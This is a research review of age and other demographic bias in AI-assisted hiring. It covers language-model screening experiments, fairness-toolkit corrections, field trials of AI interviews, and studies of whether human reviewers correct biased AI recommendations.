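Language models can also favour an applicant because of their position in a list. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank four candidates at a time. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by only about 0.11 places on average, but this was at least comparable to the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings. They did not test age. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model picked.

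Order effects would harm older applicants if the order were related to age, for example if a system listed the most recent graduates first. Randomising the order would remove this link, though individual applicants would still gain or lose by chance. Bone and colleagues put the altered profile first in exactly half of their trials, so order can't explain the age gap they found.

Forcing a model to choose between résumés can also exaggerate a difference. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared résumés that differed only in an added section about activities and interests, some of which hinted at the applicant's ethnocultural background. When the models had to pick one résumé, they overwhelmingly chose whichever came first, and the results seemed to show severe bias against minority applicants. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of the pairs.

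Bone and colleagues' main test also made the models choose between applicants, although these applicants differed in qualifications. When they repeated the test by having the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training still shifted the ratings against older applicants, but only by 0.075 points. A shift this small matters mainly when applicants are nearly tied or close to a pass mark, which is common when an employer has hundreds of applications for a few interviews.

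Some models also score the same CV differently from one run to the next. Ul Haq and colleagues had two OpenAI models score the same 572 CVs seven times. They compared each run's top five for a vacancy with the five CVs that had the best average scores. In a typical run, GPT-6.1 Sol's top five omitted 18% of those CVs, and GPT-6 Luna's omitted 30%. A single run therefore can't reliably detect a small gap between age groups. Another model in the study, Laya, gave identical scores every time but was barely better than chance at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

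### What deleting names and dates leaves behind

Employers sometimes try to prevent bias by removing personal details before screening. Chen and Xiao tested how well language models could still infer an applicant's ethnocultural background, but they did not test age. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. All the versions listed the same language skills, and only the section on community work, activities and interests changed. They then asked nine models to identify the applicant's background as Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, or to answer that they couldn't tell.

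The models identified the intended background in about 76% of cases. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, the success rate ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 69% for the strongest. An employer can easily delete a name or a list of languages, but these clues were spread through ordinary sentences, so removing them would mean removing the whole section.

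A CV probably reveals age in a similar way. A language model could react to old-fashioned hobbies, as recruiters did in Derous and Decoster's study. Even without dates, a CV may hint at age by listing six employers or a qualification that no longer exists. Chen and Xiao's results don't show whether a model would guess age from such details more or less accurately than it guessed background.

A model can identify a group without treating it worse. When Chen and Xiao had the models score each résumé against a job description, the average difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Age is more of a concern, because Bone and colleagues found that models chose differently when they were given a graduation year. An employer could delete the year, but would still have to test whether the model scored older applicants lower based on the remaining information.

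## What did experiments aimed at age bias in screening find?

Few experiments have tried to remove age bias from AI screening. Christopher Harris, a researcher at the University of Northern Colorado, ran several. In the one with the most detailed results, corrections to the software closed most of a large gap between younger and older applicants. Harris later compared these corrections with human review, and the two together reportedly worked best, but the available summary gives no figures. There is also little research on correcting hiring software for bias involving other attributes. An earlier survey that Fabris and colleagues cite covered only nine articles.

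### A model that learned from biased choices

Harris (2023), in *Mitigating Age Biases in Resume Screening AI Models*, started with a real advertisement for a mid-level IT job in London and 12 CVs from a careers website. Three executive recruiters agreed that all 12 people deserved a first interview. Harris then made 12 versions of each CV, covering every combination of three races, two sexes and two ages, about 35 and about 55. Names, student societies and charity work hinted at race or sex, while more than 20 years of work experience and a degree earned more than 20 years ago hinted at age.

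Harris hired 144 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge the CVs. They first practised until they matched the majority view of three human resources experts on four CVs out of five. They also read the UK law against discrimination by age, sex and race. Each crowdworker then saw all 12 CVs, each in a different version, and decided whom to invite for an interview.

The crowdworkers invited 75.3% of the younger versions and 53.1% of the older ones, an impact ratio of 0.71. Because the recruiters had found everyone suitable, the crowdworkers wrongly turned down nearly half of the older applicants but only a quarter of the younger ones. With 1,728 decisions in total, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The gaps for sex and race were smaller: the crowdworkers invited 68.8% of men and 59.7% of women, and between 62.0% and 66.1% of each racial group. Age was about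 as noticeable as the other attributes, since 69% of the crowdworkers said they were aware of it, compared with 67% for race and 72% for sex.

Harris next trained a small neural network on the crowdworkers' decisions. It selected 75.8% of younger applicants and 52.5% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.69, which reproduced the crowdworkers' age gap almost exactly. The gap between men and women shrank from 9.1 points to 4.1, but none of the changes was statistically significant. An earlier study, Harris (2022), in *Age Bias*, also had people rate CVs for an IT job and likewise found that age bias was more common than race or gender bias and harder for algorithms to ignore.

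The crowdworkers were not recruiters, and their choices had no consequences for them. Some may also have thought that people with over 20 years of experience were overqualified for a mid-level job. The 0.71 figure is therefore only a rough guide to how real recruiters behave. These limitations matter less for the next part of the experiment, which only needed a biased model to correct.

### How a fairness toolkit corrects a model

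A fairness toolkit can change the data a model learns from, the way it learns, or the decisions it produces. Harris tried three corrections from AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed, and three from Microsoft's Fairlearn. One correction appears in both toolkits, so there were five different corrections in total.

Disparate impact removal changes data such as years of experience so that the figures no longer reveal an applicant's age group. The software ranks older and younger applicants separately, then gives people with the same rank in each group the same figure. If the middle older applicant has 26 years of experience and the middle younger one has 8, both might be recorded as having 17. The model can still identify applicants who have a lot of experience for their age group.

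Correlation removal is a simpler way to change the data. It works out how far each piece of information differs between the groups on average, and subtracts that difference:

corrected value = original value − b × (age group − average age group)

Here the age group is 1 for an older applicant and 0 for a younger one, and b is the older group's average minus the younger group's. Suppose the groups are the same size and their averages are 26 and 8 years, so b is 18. The adjustment then subtracts 9 years from every older applicant's figure and adds 9 to every younger applicant's. Both averages become 17, but the groups can still differ in other ways. If older applicants' careers vary much more in length, an unusually high or low figure will still suggest that someone is older.

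Adversarial debiasing, the method in both toolkits, changes how the model learns by training a second model alongside it. The main model predicts who should get an interview, and the second uses that prediction to guess the applicant's age group. When the guesses are good, the software adjusts the main model so its predictions reveal less about age but stay as accurate as possible. Ideally, the guesses end up no better than chance.

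Exponentiated gradient trains the model many times. After each round, the software measures the gap in selection rates. If older applicants are selected less often, it increases the penalty for rejecting them in the next round. At the end, it keeps a weighted mixture of the models and picks one at random for each decision, so two identical applications can get different results.

Equalised-odds post-processing leaves the model alone and changes some of its decisions. The aim is for the model to select the same share of suitable applicants from both groups, and also the same share of unsuitable ones:

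P(selected | suitable, older) = P(selected | suitable, younger)

P(selected | unsuitable, older) = P(selected | unsuitable, younger)

The software calculates how many decisions it must reverse in each group, then picks which ones to reverse at random. For example, it might turn a tenth of the older group's rejections into interviews.

Of these methods, adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient need age data only for past applicants, for training. The other three also need the age group of each new applicant, which many employers don't record. The law may not allow employers to use age in this way.

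### How much of the gap the corrections closed

The table shows the selection rates that Harris reports, with the gaps and impact ratios calculated from them.

| Correction | Younger selected | Older selected | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% | 52.5% | 23.3 | 0.69 |
| **AI Fairness 360** | | | | |
| Disparate impact removal | 69.2% | 59.1% | 10.1 | 0.85 |
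| Adversarial debiasing | 70.1% | 58.2% | 11.9 | 0.83 |
| Equalised odds | 68.3% | 60.0% | 8.3 | 0.88 |
| All three | 65.4% | 62.9% | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| **Fairlearn** | | | | |
| Correlation removal | 70.2% | 58.1% | 12.1 | 0.83 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 71.7% | 56.6% | 15.1 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 69.6% | 58.7% | 10.9 | 0.84 |
| All three | 67.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 | 0.91 |

Every correction used alone removed at least a third of the gap, and all but exponentiated gradient raised the impact ratio above four-fifths. Combining three corrections worked much better than any one alone. This fits an earlier experiment with 150 applicants for three jobs, which found that more effective corrections were also more complex (Harris, 2020, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms for Decision Making*).

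In every row, older applicants gained exactly as many percentage points as younger ones lost, and with the best combination each group's rate moved by 10.4 points. Someone has to lose a place if the number of interviews is fixed. But the recruiters had judged all these applicants suitable, so the corrected model turned away about 35% of suitable younger applicants, up from 24%.

### Figures that don't add up

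Some of the fairness measures in the 2023 paper don't follow from its selection rates. Before any correction, the statistical parity difference should be 0.758 − 0.525 = 0.233, but the paper gives 0.308. Harris may have divided the gap by the younger group's selection rate, since 0.233 ÷ 0.758 is 0.307. The same calculation closely reproduces the paper's figures for the three separate AI Fairness 360 corrections.

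This calculation doesn't match the paper's figures for the combinations. For all three AI Fairness 360 corrections together, it gives 0.038, while the paper reports 0.069. The paper also reports ratios, dividing the younger group's rate by the older group's. Inverted, these are 0.93 for the AI Fairness 360 combination and 0.89 for Fairlearn's, slightly worse than the 0.96 and 0.91 in the table. Both combinations are well above four-fifths on either set of figures. The reported ratio for equalised odds differs much more from the table, inverting to 0.72 instead of 0.88, but this looks like a misprint of 1.38 for 1.138.

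A more serious omission is that the paper doesn't say how accurate the models were before or after correction. A model that picked applicants at random would have no age gap, but it would be useless. The equalised-odds result allows a rough estimate for one model, if "suitable" means that the crowdworkers invited the applicant. Let t be the share of those applicants the model selected, and f the share it selected of those the crowdworkers rejected. If the correction worked as intended, t and f are the same for both age groups, and each group's selection rate is:

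selection rate = f + (t − f) × share the crowdworkers invited

Putting in the figures for both groups gives t as about 0.78 and f as about 0.40. The corrected model would then have agreed with the crowdworkers about 71% of the time. Inviting everyone would have agreed with them 64% of the time, so the model was not very discerning. Without a figure for the uncorrected model, though, we can't tell how much the correction reduced accuracy. Agreement with biased crowdworkers is also a poor measure of quality.

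The same formula shows a weakness in equalised odds. A model that copied the crowdworkers perfectly would have a t of 1 and an f of 0 for both groups, so it would meet the standard and still keep the whole 22-point age gap. An employer that uses this correction needs a measure of suitability that is not itself biased against older people.

The test was also small, with one job and 12 basic CVs. The paper describes the test set both as 32 unseen CVs and as a third of the crowdworkers' decisions. If it was a third of the decisions, the model had probably been trained on the same CVs. Each age group would have had about 288 decisions, giving the gap between them a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, which is too wide to show which toolkit is better. It's also unclear how Harris combined the three Fairlearn corrections, because two of them are different ways of training the model.

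Harris expects the toolkits to achieve less with the more varied CVs that real employers receive, and considers the process too much work for most companies. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that the toolkits supply measures and corrections but leave users to assemble an audit from them, and that they work mainly at the level of groups. An employer could therefore close the overall gap and still not know whether age explained a particular rejection.

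### Why age was harder to correct than race or sex

Harris found that both toolkits reduced age bias by a smaller proportion than race or gender bias. On the paper's own measure, the AI Fairness 360 combination removed 78% of the age gap, 82% of the gender gap and 88% of the race gap. The Fairlearn combination removed 67% of the age gap, 76% of the gender gap and 83% of the race gap.

This comparison is shaky because the starting gaps for gender and race don't match the selection rates either. The uncorrected model selected 66.3% of men and 62.2% of women, a gap of 0.041, but the paper reports a gender gap of 0.206 before correction and 0.038 after it. If the starting gap was 0.041, the toolkit barely reduced it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that age bias is harder to correct than gender or race bias.

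There is still good reason to expect it to be. In these CVs, the clues to race and sex were mostly names and memberships, whereas a main clue to age was length of experience. In an earlier study, *Making Better Job Hiring Decisions using “Human in the Loop” Techniques*, Harris asked 13 human resources specialists which features of an application mattered most. Years of relevant experience came first, appearing in seven of their top-ten lists. When a correction records applicants with 26 and 8 years of experience as both having 17, the model can no longer score the first applicant higher for having more experience.

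Harris suggests having the software count only the last 15 to 20 years of work and ignore graduation dates. This would keep older applicants under consideration, unlike a cap that rejects anyone with too much experience. With a 15-year limit, a 55-year-old might look the same as a 40-year-old, but would still look older than a 30-year-old with eight years of work. Harris also proposes treating the ability to mentor colleagues as a qualification for suitable jobs, so that the software could give credit for some long careers. The 2023 study did not test either idea.

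### Adding human reviewers

In the 2024 conference paper *Combining Human-in-the-Loop Systems and AI Fairness Toolkits*, Harris tested human review, fairness toolkits, and both together to see whether combining people and software works better. "Human-in-the-loop" means that people take part in a process that software would otherwise handle alone.

The IEEE Computer Society's summary of the work, *A New Standard for Ethical Hiring* (2025), reports that combining human reviewers with AI screening was the best way to reduce age bias. The measures included statistical parity difference and disparate impact, but the summary gives no figures for any of the three approaches. This account is based on the summary, not the full paper.

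The size of the improvement matters because reviewers could add very little if toolkits alone had raised the impact ratio to 0.96, as in the 2023 study. The summary also leaves out who the reviewers were, whether they saw the AI's scores, and whether they could bring back applicants the software had rejected. It describes human reviewers in general as people whose expertise helps them spot bias that software misses.

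Later papers repeat the 2024 paper's conclusion without adding evidence, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of gender in real recruitment, Kaya and Bogers (2026) cite the 2024 paper in one sentence as showing that the combination is effective across age groups. They also note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites the same 2024 paper and calls the combination "a robust strategy".

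The 2023 results suggest one way that adding human reviewers could increase the age disparity. Suppose the best-corrected model screened applicants first, and reviewers with the crowdworkers' preferences then chose among those it passed. About 49% of younger applicants and 33% of older ones would pass both stages, an impact ratio of 0.68. The toolkit would still help, since the ratio would be 0.49 without the correction, but older applicants would do much better relative to younger ones if the corrected model decided alone. The reviewers in the 2024 experiment may have been less biased than the crowdworkers or had a different role.

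One such role is to help train the model, as in Harris's earlier study of hiring for five management jobs. Three experts highlighted the words and phrases that had influenced their rankings, and the software used this feedback to set its rules. Harris scored how well the software identified the applicants whom a separate panel of experts considered relevant. The score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of the software's picks that were relevant with the share of relevant applicants it found. With feedback, the score rose from 0.588 to 0.685 when the software learned from applicants for a single job, and from 0.609 to 0.706 when it learned from applicants for all five.

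The study didn't measure age bias, and better agreement with experts could make age bias worse if the experts prefer younger people. The 13 specialists Harris consulted didn't agree on what to look for. The similarity between their rankings of important features was only about 0.2, where 1 means identical. Harris warned that some of the features they chose, such as having no gaps in employment, could introduce bias. The features also included salary expectations, which tend to rise with age.

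### Reducing age bias in language models

The model in Harris's 2023 study learned only from the crowdworkers how to choose applicants, so its impact ratio of 0.69 is weak evidence about today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of other text. Employers that buy access to a language model also usually can't retrain it with a fairness toolkit. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to reduce age bias in these models.

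Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Age-Related Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two methods for reducing age bias. In one, a model checks its own answer for age bias and revises it. In the other, several models debate an answer until they reach a consensus. They also changed the point of view in the information given to the model, to get answers that suited people of different ages. Their system, FairLLM, reduced age bias across several data sets and did better on fairness measures than existing techniques.

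The study lists human-in-the-loop mechanisms among its methods, but models do the checking in both approaches. It therefore does not compare self-correction with human review. A debate between models may also miss a bias they all share. This is a particular concern for hiring, because all ten models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger applicants.

*AGR* (2024) describes a way to reduce age bias while training a language model. Developers often train these models by rewarding answers that people prefer, and the researchers added a reward for answering equally well for different age groups. The models' answers became more accurate, and the differences between age groups shrank. But a model that answers questions equally well for all ages could still favor the younger of two applicants.

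## What happened when real recruiters worked with AI screening?

Four field studies have tested AI in real recruitment. Their findings on gender and on the quality of the people selected are mostly encouraging, but none of their main results compares applicants over 40 with younger ones. The closest evidence on age is less encouraging. In one study, an AI interview moved younger applicants up the ranking. In two, experienced people were somewhat more likely to drop out when the next step was an automated interview.

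### An AI interview for a junior developer job

About 37,000 people applied when micro1, a recruitment software company, advertised a junior web developer job on LinkedIn. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, randomly assigned 30% of them to a conventional route and 70% to an AI interview route, both of which combined software with human reviewers. In the conventional route, software scored each CV from 0 to 100 by its keywords, and recruiters looked at the score and the application before choosing whom to interview. Applicants in the other route were invited to a video interview with an AI, which asked questions for up to 45 minutes and graded their skills. Recruiters then chose among those who passed, using the AI's report, the recording and the transcript, but not the CV score.

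The recruiters sent 35 people from each route to a final interview with someone who didn't know which route they had taken. Twelve of the CV group passed (34%), compared with 19 of the AI group (54%).

The gap of 20 percentage points amounts to seven people. If the two routes were equally good, a gap this big would occur by chance about one time in ten. Adjusting for the finalists' backgrounds raises the gap to 26 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The AI group was nearly three times as large, which gave recruiters more good people to find, but this explains at most 4.5 points of the gap, according to an estimate in the latest version of the paper. The pass rates count finalists who didn't turn up as failures, so part of the gap could reflect how keen people were rather than how skilled.

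The conventional route was also a weak comparison, because 1,400 applicants got the top keyword score, which made the score little help in choosing 35. Recruiters who read the CVs carefully without it might have done better. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, which has an interest in the result. However, an outside coder who read 60 of the AI interviews agreed with the AI about all three required skills in 54 of them.

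Five months later, Aka and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn. About 23% of those who had passed the AI interview had found a new job, compared with 18% of those with the top CV score. But people who completed the AI interview and failed had done nearly as well as those who passed, so willingness to spend 40 minutes on an interview may have been a better sign of a strong applicant than the AI's pass mark. The 35 people whom recruiters picked from the AI route did best, which suggests that the recruiters improved on the AI's selection.

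### Did the AI prefer younger applicants?

Aka and colleagues conclude that the AI tended to select younger applicants with less experience. Everyone who completed the AI interview also had a CV score, so the researchers could rank the same people both ways. They compared the third of applicants whose rank rose most under the AI's scoring with the third whose rank fell most.

| | Rose most | Fell most |
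| --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Average years of experience | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Average CV score | 72.0 | 97.6 |

This result suggests that older applicants had an advantage under the CV keyword score and lost some or all of it when the employer switched to the AI interview. It doesn't show that the AI marked people down for being older, because random scores would have produced a similar pattern. Applicants with top CV scores could only have fallen, and those with low scores would mostly have risen. The CV score seems to reward experience, so the applicants who rose would have been younger and less experienced.

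Most of the changes in rank also happened far from the 35 finalist places. About 5,560 people completed the AI interview, and someone who rose from 5,000th to 3,000th counts as having gained, though neither rank would have made them a finalist. Comparing the ages of the two sets of finalists would be more informative, although with so few people only a large difference would be detectable.

The experiment gives no result for people over 40. The average applicant was 25, and few can have been over 40. The latest version of the paper adds an experiment on four kinds of technical job, but it gives no result for that age group either, and the average age for each kind of job was only 26 to 30.

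One finding might favour older applicants. About a fifth of the people who took the AI interview were unfamiliar with at least one of the three required skills, though the paper treats them as having claimed those skills. This was most common among the younger and less experienced. An interview can expose such claims, which a keyword filter would reward. But "younger" here means below the average age of about 25, so the pattern may not continue to age 50.

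The AI could choose only among people who completed its interview, and about three-quarters of the applicants on that route did not. Those who dropped out were slightly older and more experienced. Each extra year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Among people with the same experience, age made no measurable difference. The effect of experience still falls more heavily on older applicants, because the study counted experience as the years since a person's first listed job, which rises almost automatically with age.

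If the same pattern held for applicants with 20 more years of experience than average, their completion rate would fall from 24% to about 17%, an impact ratio of about 0.7 before the AI's scores had any effect. This is only an illustration, because few applicants had careers that long. Experience, education, sex and CV score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

### Recruiters who saw the AI's list first

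A study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, comes closer to testing the combination because it compares recruiters alone, AI alone and both together, though it measured gender rather than age. For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contacts about 15 to 25. This step comes before the interview decision, since the people contacted may not have applied for the job or even heard of it.

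Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters who, since 2023, have received an AI's list of 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search. The recruiters can work through the list and then search for more people themselves, or skip it and go straight to their own search. The study covered 58,765 jobs over 27 months, and recruiters used the list for 37,070 of them.

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness among everyone whose CV was online in a given month. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate at which they contacted men, which gives the gender equivalent of an impact ratio. For the AI alone, they supposed that the recruiter had contacted the same number of people for each job, but taken them from the top of the list. The table gives the monthly averages.

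| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters alone (list skipped) | 0.81 |
| AI and recruiters together | 0.85 |
| Together: people chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Together: people found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

When recruiters worked through the AI's list, they chose men and women more evenly than the AI's own ranking did, but less evenly than recruiters who had skipped the list. The combination did best because recruiters who had seen the list and then searched for themselves reached a ratio of 0.88, the best in the study. The ratio also rose as they looked more closely at candidates, from 0.73 for those who appeared on their screens to 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted.

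Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse shortlist. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender in the search results, which makes this explanation less plausible, although the rest of a CV can hint at gender. Laboratory experiments are better suited to finding out why recruiters chose as they did, because researchers can control what reviewers see.

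A more mundane explanation is that the jobs were different. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs weren't assigned at random. The AI's rankings offer a rough check, because the same AI produced a list for every job. Its ratio was 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and about 0.68, calculated from the overall average, for the jobs where they didn't. The jobs where recruiters used the list therefore probably favoured women slightly more, whether the AI or a recruiter chose the candidates. That could account for much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

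The comparison between the AI alone and the AI with recruiters is more reliable because it can be made within the same jobs, where the ratio rose from 0.71 for the AI's top candidates to 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that adding recruiters to AI screening helped women, but much weaker evidence that women did better than they would have with recruiters alone.

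The ratio also isn't adjusted for who was qualified for which job. Within individual job categories, it ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing. An overall figure below 1 might partly reflect which vacancies Jobindex had to fill. There was no sign of a trade-off between fairness and candidate interest, since candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the recruiter's choices were more even.

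Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in September 2021 to keep recruiters from considering either. Kaya and Bogers could infer most of the missing genders from first names, but first names predict age much less accurately, and their study leaves age to future research. Recruiters could still see each person's education and work experience, which usually reveal more about age than about gender. If the AI's list skewed towards younger people, a recruiter might notice and look for older ones, or might assume the list showed the ideal candidate and search for more people like those on it. We can't tell from the gender result which would happen.

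### AI that asks the questions, and AI that marks the answers

AI can also interview applicants without evaluating them, although this isn't AI screening as such. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied this in *Voice AI in Firms*, using 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test, and made every hiring decision.

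In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants got a job offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, although the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The AI covered more topics per interview on average, and recruiters gave its interviews better scores, mostly because they gave more medium marks and fewer low ones. When they decided on offers, they relied less on these scores and more on the language test.

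In a survey, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. The main results combine applicants of all ages, so they can't show whether older applicants shared in the gains. The shift towards test scores could help or harm older applicants, depending on whether they do better in tests or in conversation.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment led from Monash University, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators. Applicants recorded answers to five standard questions without an interviewer present. A widely used commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews separately. The AI used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

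The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'. The main results compare scores by gender and race, but not by age. Using a transcript should remove some clues to age, such as a face or a voice, but applicants can still hint at their age in what they say, for example by describing a project from 1998.

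The AI's scores also predicted applicants' later success better than the recruiters' scores did. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average applicant and one in the top sixth, were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later. The same difference in recruiters' scores corresponded to a 4-point increase, which fell to about 1 point after accounting for the AI's score. The AI's scores still explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

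Applicants with high AI scores were also more likely to have a senior job title a year later, while the recruiters' scores showed no such link. People in senior jobs tend to be older, so this is weak evidence that the tool didn't penalise long careers, but it can't replace a comparison of older and younger applicants' scores.

Avery and colleagues found that the recruiters' scores for the first answer had correlations above 0.8 with their scores for the other four, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Recruiters seem to have formed an early impression and stuck to it. On video, an applicant's apparent age is part of that impression, so it could affect all five scores. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

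### Who goes ahead when AI is involved

Many applicants can drop out at automated steps before anyone judges them. Avery and colleagues told 3,296 applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly varied the next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Others were invited to a live or recorded online interview.

| Applicants | Confirmed interest | Did live interview | Did recorded interview |
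| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| At least 8 years' relevant experience | 88% | 77% | 39% |
| At least 14 years' relevant experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |

Experienced applicants were slightly more willing than average to click a link, but slightly less willing to record an interview. The differences are small, and the live interview figures come from just 94 people, of whom probably nine had 14 years' experience. Experience is also an imperfect stand-in for age, since the last row includes people in their late thirties and would leave out a 50-year-old who recently changed career.

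Being asked to record an interview deterred people much more than being told that AI would evaluate it. Among those invited to record an interview, the researchers told about half that AI would evaluate it and the rest that people would. The completion rate was only 3 percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 6 points lower for video than for audio. In a follow-up survey, 606 people with suitable skills imagined getting one of the invitations. Those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, so they expected more competition. They also rated the recorded interview as less fair.

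In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) ran an online experiment, not a field study, that kept the effort the same and changed only the evaluator. The 1,191 UK participants wrote a short application based on their work on a maths task. For each of four ways of evaluating the applications, they then chose between a guaranteed £4 and a gamble that paid £16 if their application ranked first out of four.

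When a person evaluated alone, 33% of both men and women applied. When ChatGPT evaluated alone, 30% of men and 29% of women did. When a person had the final say after seeing ChatGPT's score, 32% of men and 31% of women applied, and neither drop from 33% was statistically significant. When ChatGPT had the final say after seeing the person's score, the rates were 31% and 30%, and the drop was statistically significant only for women. People who disliked competition accounted for most of the decline.

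Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants were 44 years old on average, so many must have been over 40. The main results compare men with women, and competitive people with others, but not older people with younger ones. The same data could probably show whether AI evaluation puts off older applicants more than younger ones.

Applicants may prefer AI when given a choice. In Jabarian and Henkel's Philippine experiment, 78% of those who could choose picked the AI interviewer, and people with lower test scores were more likely to do so. However, 5% of applicants ended their AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. The AI interview replaced one that applicants would have had to do anyway, and the firm told them that a person would make the decision. In the developer experiment, the AI interview was an extra step that the conventional route didn't have. Aka and colleagues calculate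 that applicants spent about 45 hours for each hour it saved recruiters.

Extra hurdles are likely to put off people with less free time or better alternatives. Some of them will be older applicants who already have a good job, though an older person who has been out of work for months may be more willing than most to keep going.

### How selection can improve while the age gap widens

An employer usually judges a new process by the people who reach the end of it, whereas an impact ratio depends on everyone who applied. Suppose 1,000 younger and 200 older people apply for a job. Under the old process, recruiters interview 5% of each group, or 50 younger and 10 older applicants. Of those 60, 20 do well. The employer then adds an AI interview. More of the older applicants drop out, and recruiters now interview 54 younger people and 6 older ones. Of these 60, 32 do well.

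In this example, the success rate rises from 33% to 53%, about as much as in the developer experiment, but the impact ratio for interviews falls from 1 to 0.56. No one has to misjudge an older applicant for this to happen. The AI interview can be an excellent test of the people who take it and still leave the employer with fewer older people to choose from.

The gap can widen even if nobody drops out. A CV score that counts years of experience favours people with long careers, whether or not the extra years make them better at the job. If a skills interview predicts performance better, the employer gains by switching to it, but older applicants lose any advantage the CV score gave them. Some would call that advantage undeserved, but it may also have offset a disadvantage elsewhere, such as recruiters' preference for younger people, which would remain after the switch.

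Some of the improvement may also not be real. In the developer experiment, the final interviewers didn't know which route a finalist had taken, but they could guess finalists' ages from meeting them and from their application materials. Suppose interviewers pass 60% of younger finalists and only 40% of equally able older ones. A shortlist of 50 younger and 10 older people would have a pass rate of 57%. Replacing the 10 older people with younger ones who are no better would raise it to 60%.

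Measuring applicants' quality by whether they find a new job within a year has the same weakness, because other employers may also prefer younger applicants. Performance at work would be a fairer test, provided managers don't also rate older staff unfairly. The Philippine experiment comes closest to measuring this, since it recorded whether people stayed for a month, but that is an easy standard to meet.

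## Do reviewers correct a biased AI recommendation or follow it?

In experiments, reviewers have mostly failed to correct a biased AI. In one large experiment on race, people's choices closely matched the AI's recommendations, no matter how biased those were. In another, recruiters and bankers mostly relied on their own judgment, but a discriminatory AI still shifted their choices toward its bias. Only the second experiment recorded applicants' ages, and neither tested whether reviewers would notice an AI's bias against older applicants.

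Many employers count on reviewers to catch biased AI recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

### Following an AI with racial preferences

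Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform to choose candidates for interviews, and obtained usable data from 528. The experiment covered eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five men's CVs and pick three. The men's names and membership of student and heritage societies suggested that two were White and two belonged to another group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). These four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant picked him.

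Participants therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. They did this first without AI, then in three rounds with simulated AI recommendations. In one round, the AI was neutral and recommended one applicant from each group. In another, it was moderately biased, either matching the bias of three real language models the researchers had tested or favoring the opposite group equally strongly. In the third, it was severely biased and recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant picked two White applicants.

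| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with a neutral AI. They reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly. When the job was high-status, for example, the AI favoured White applicants 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it in roughly nine rounds out of ten.

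Even someone who followed the AI had to pick one man from the group it rejected, so the 90% figure means that 95% of the White applicants and 55% of the others would get interviews. The racial equivalent of an impact ratio would be 0.58, and the lowest value the design allows is 0.5.

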